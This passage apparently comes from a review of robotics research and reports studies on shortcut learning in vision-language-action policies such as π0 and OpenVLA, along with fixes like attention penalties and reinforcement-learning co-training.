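Here v_g is the image route's contribution to the velocity and v_d is the direct route's. The researchers measured each by blocking that route, and used a = 5 and b = 1. Success on the original tasks fell only slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. Strengthening the influence of the whole instruction was less reliable. When a can of soup was moved, it reduced correct reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50, and the arm mostly went to the butter now in the soup's old place. Pathway-separated guidance barely helped π0, which reached the moved object in only 6 of 500 episodes.

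Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, fine-tuned policies with a penalty that encourages their attention to match a mask of the robot and the relevant objects in each image. They tested the policies with three to five unrelated objects added to the table. For π0.5, the overlap between attention and human-labeled relevant regions rose from 0.16 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, and success improved too.

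However, a policy can attend to the right region and still pursue the wrong goal. Gerigk and colleagues penalized attention to the image so strongly that the instruction was the dominant influence by their measure, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of swapped episodes. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the direct route, correct reaches more than doubled, but attention to the object hardly changed.

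Reinforcement learning can also supplement imitation. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, first trained OpenVLA and π0.5 to imitate real and simulated demonstrations. They then used reinforcement learning in a simulator while continuing to train the models on the real demonstrations. On four real-robot tasks, with 164 trials for each model and method, average success rose from 40% with imitation alone on the same data to 64% for OpenVLA, and from 46% to 66% for π0.5. π0.5 also lost less of its success on a pick-and-place task with unfamiliar objects or starting poses after reinforcement learning than after imitation alone.

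The study measured only whether the robots succeeded, so they may have become better at moving, at choosing targets or at both. Reinforcement learning could correct a shortcut, since a robot that completes the wrong task earns no reward. But this requires a simulator that gives different instructions in the same scene.
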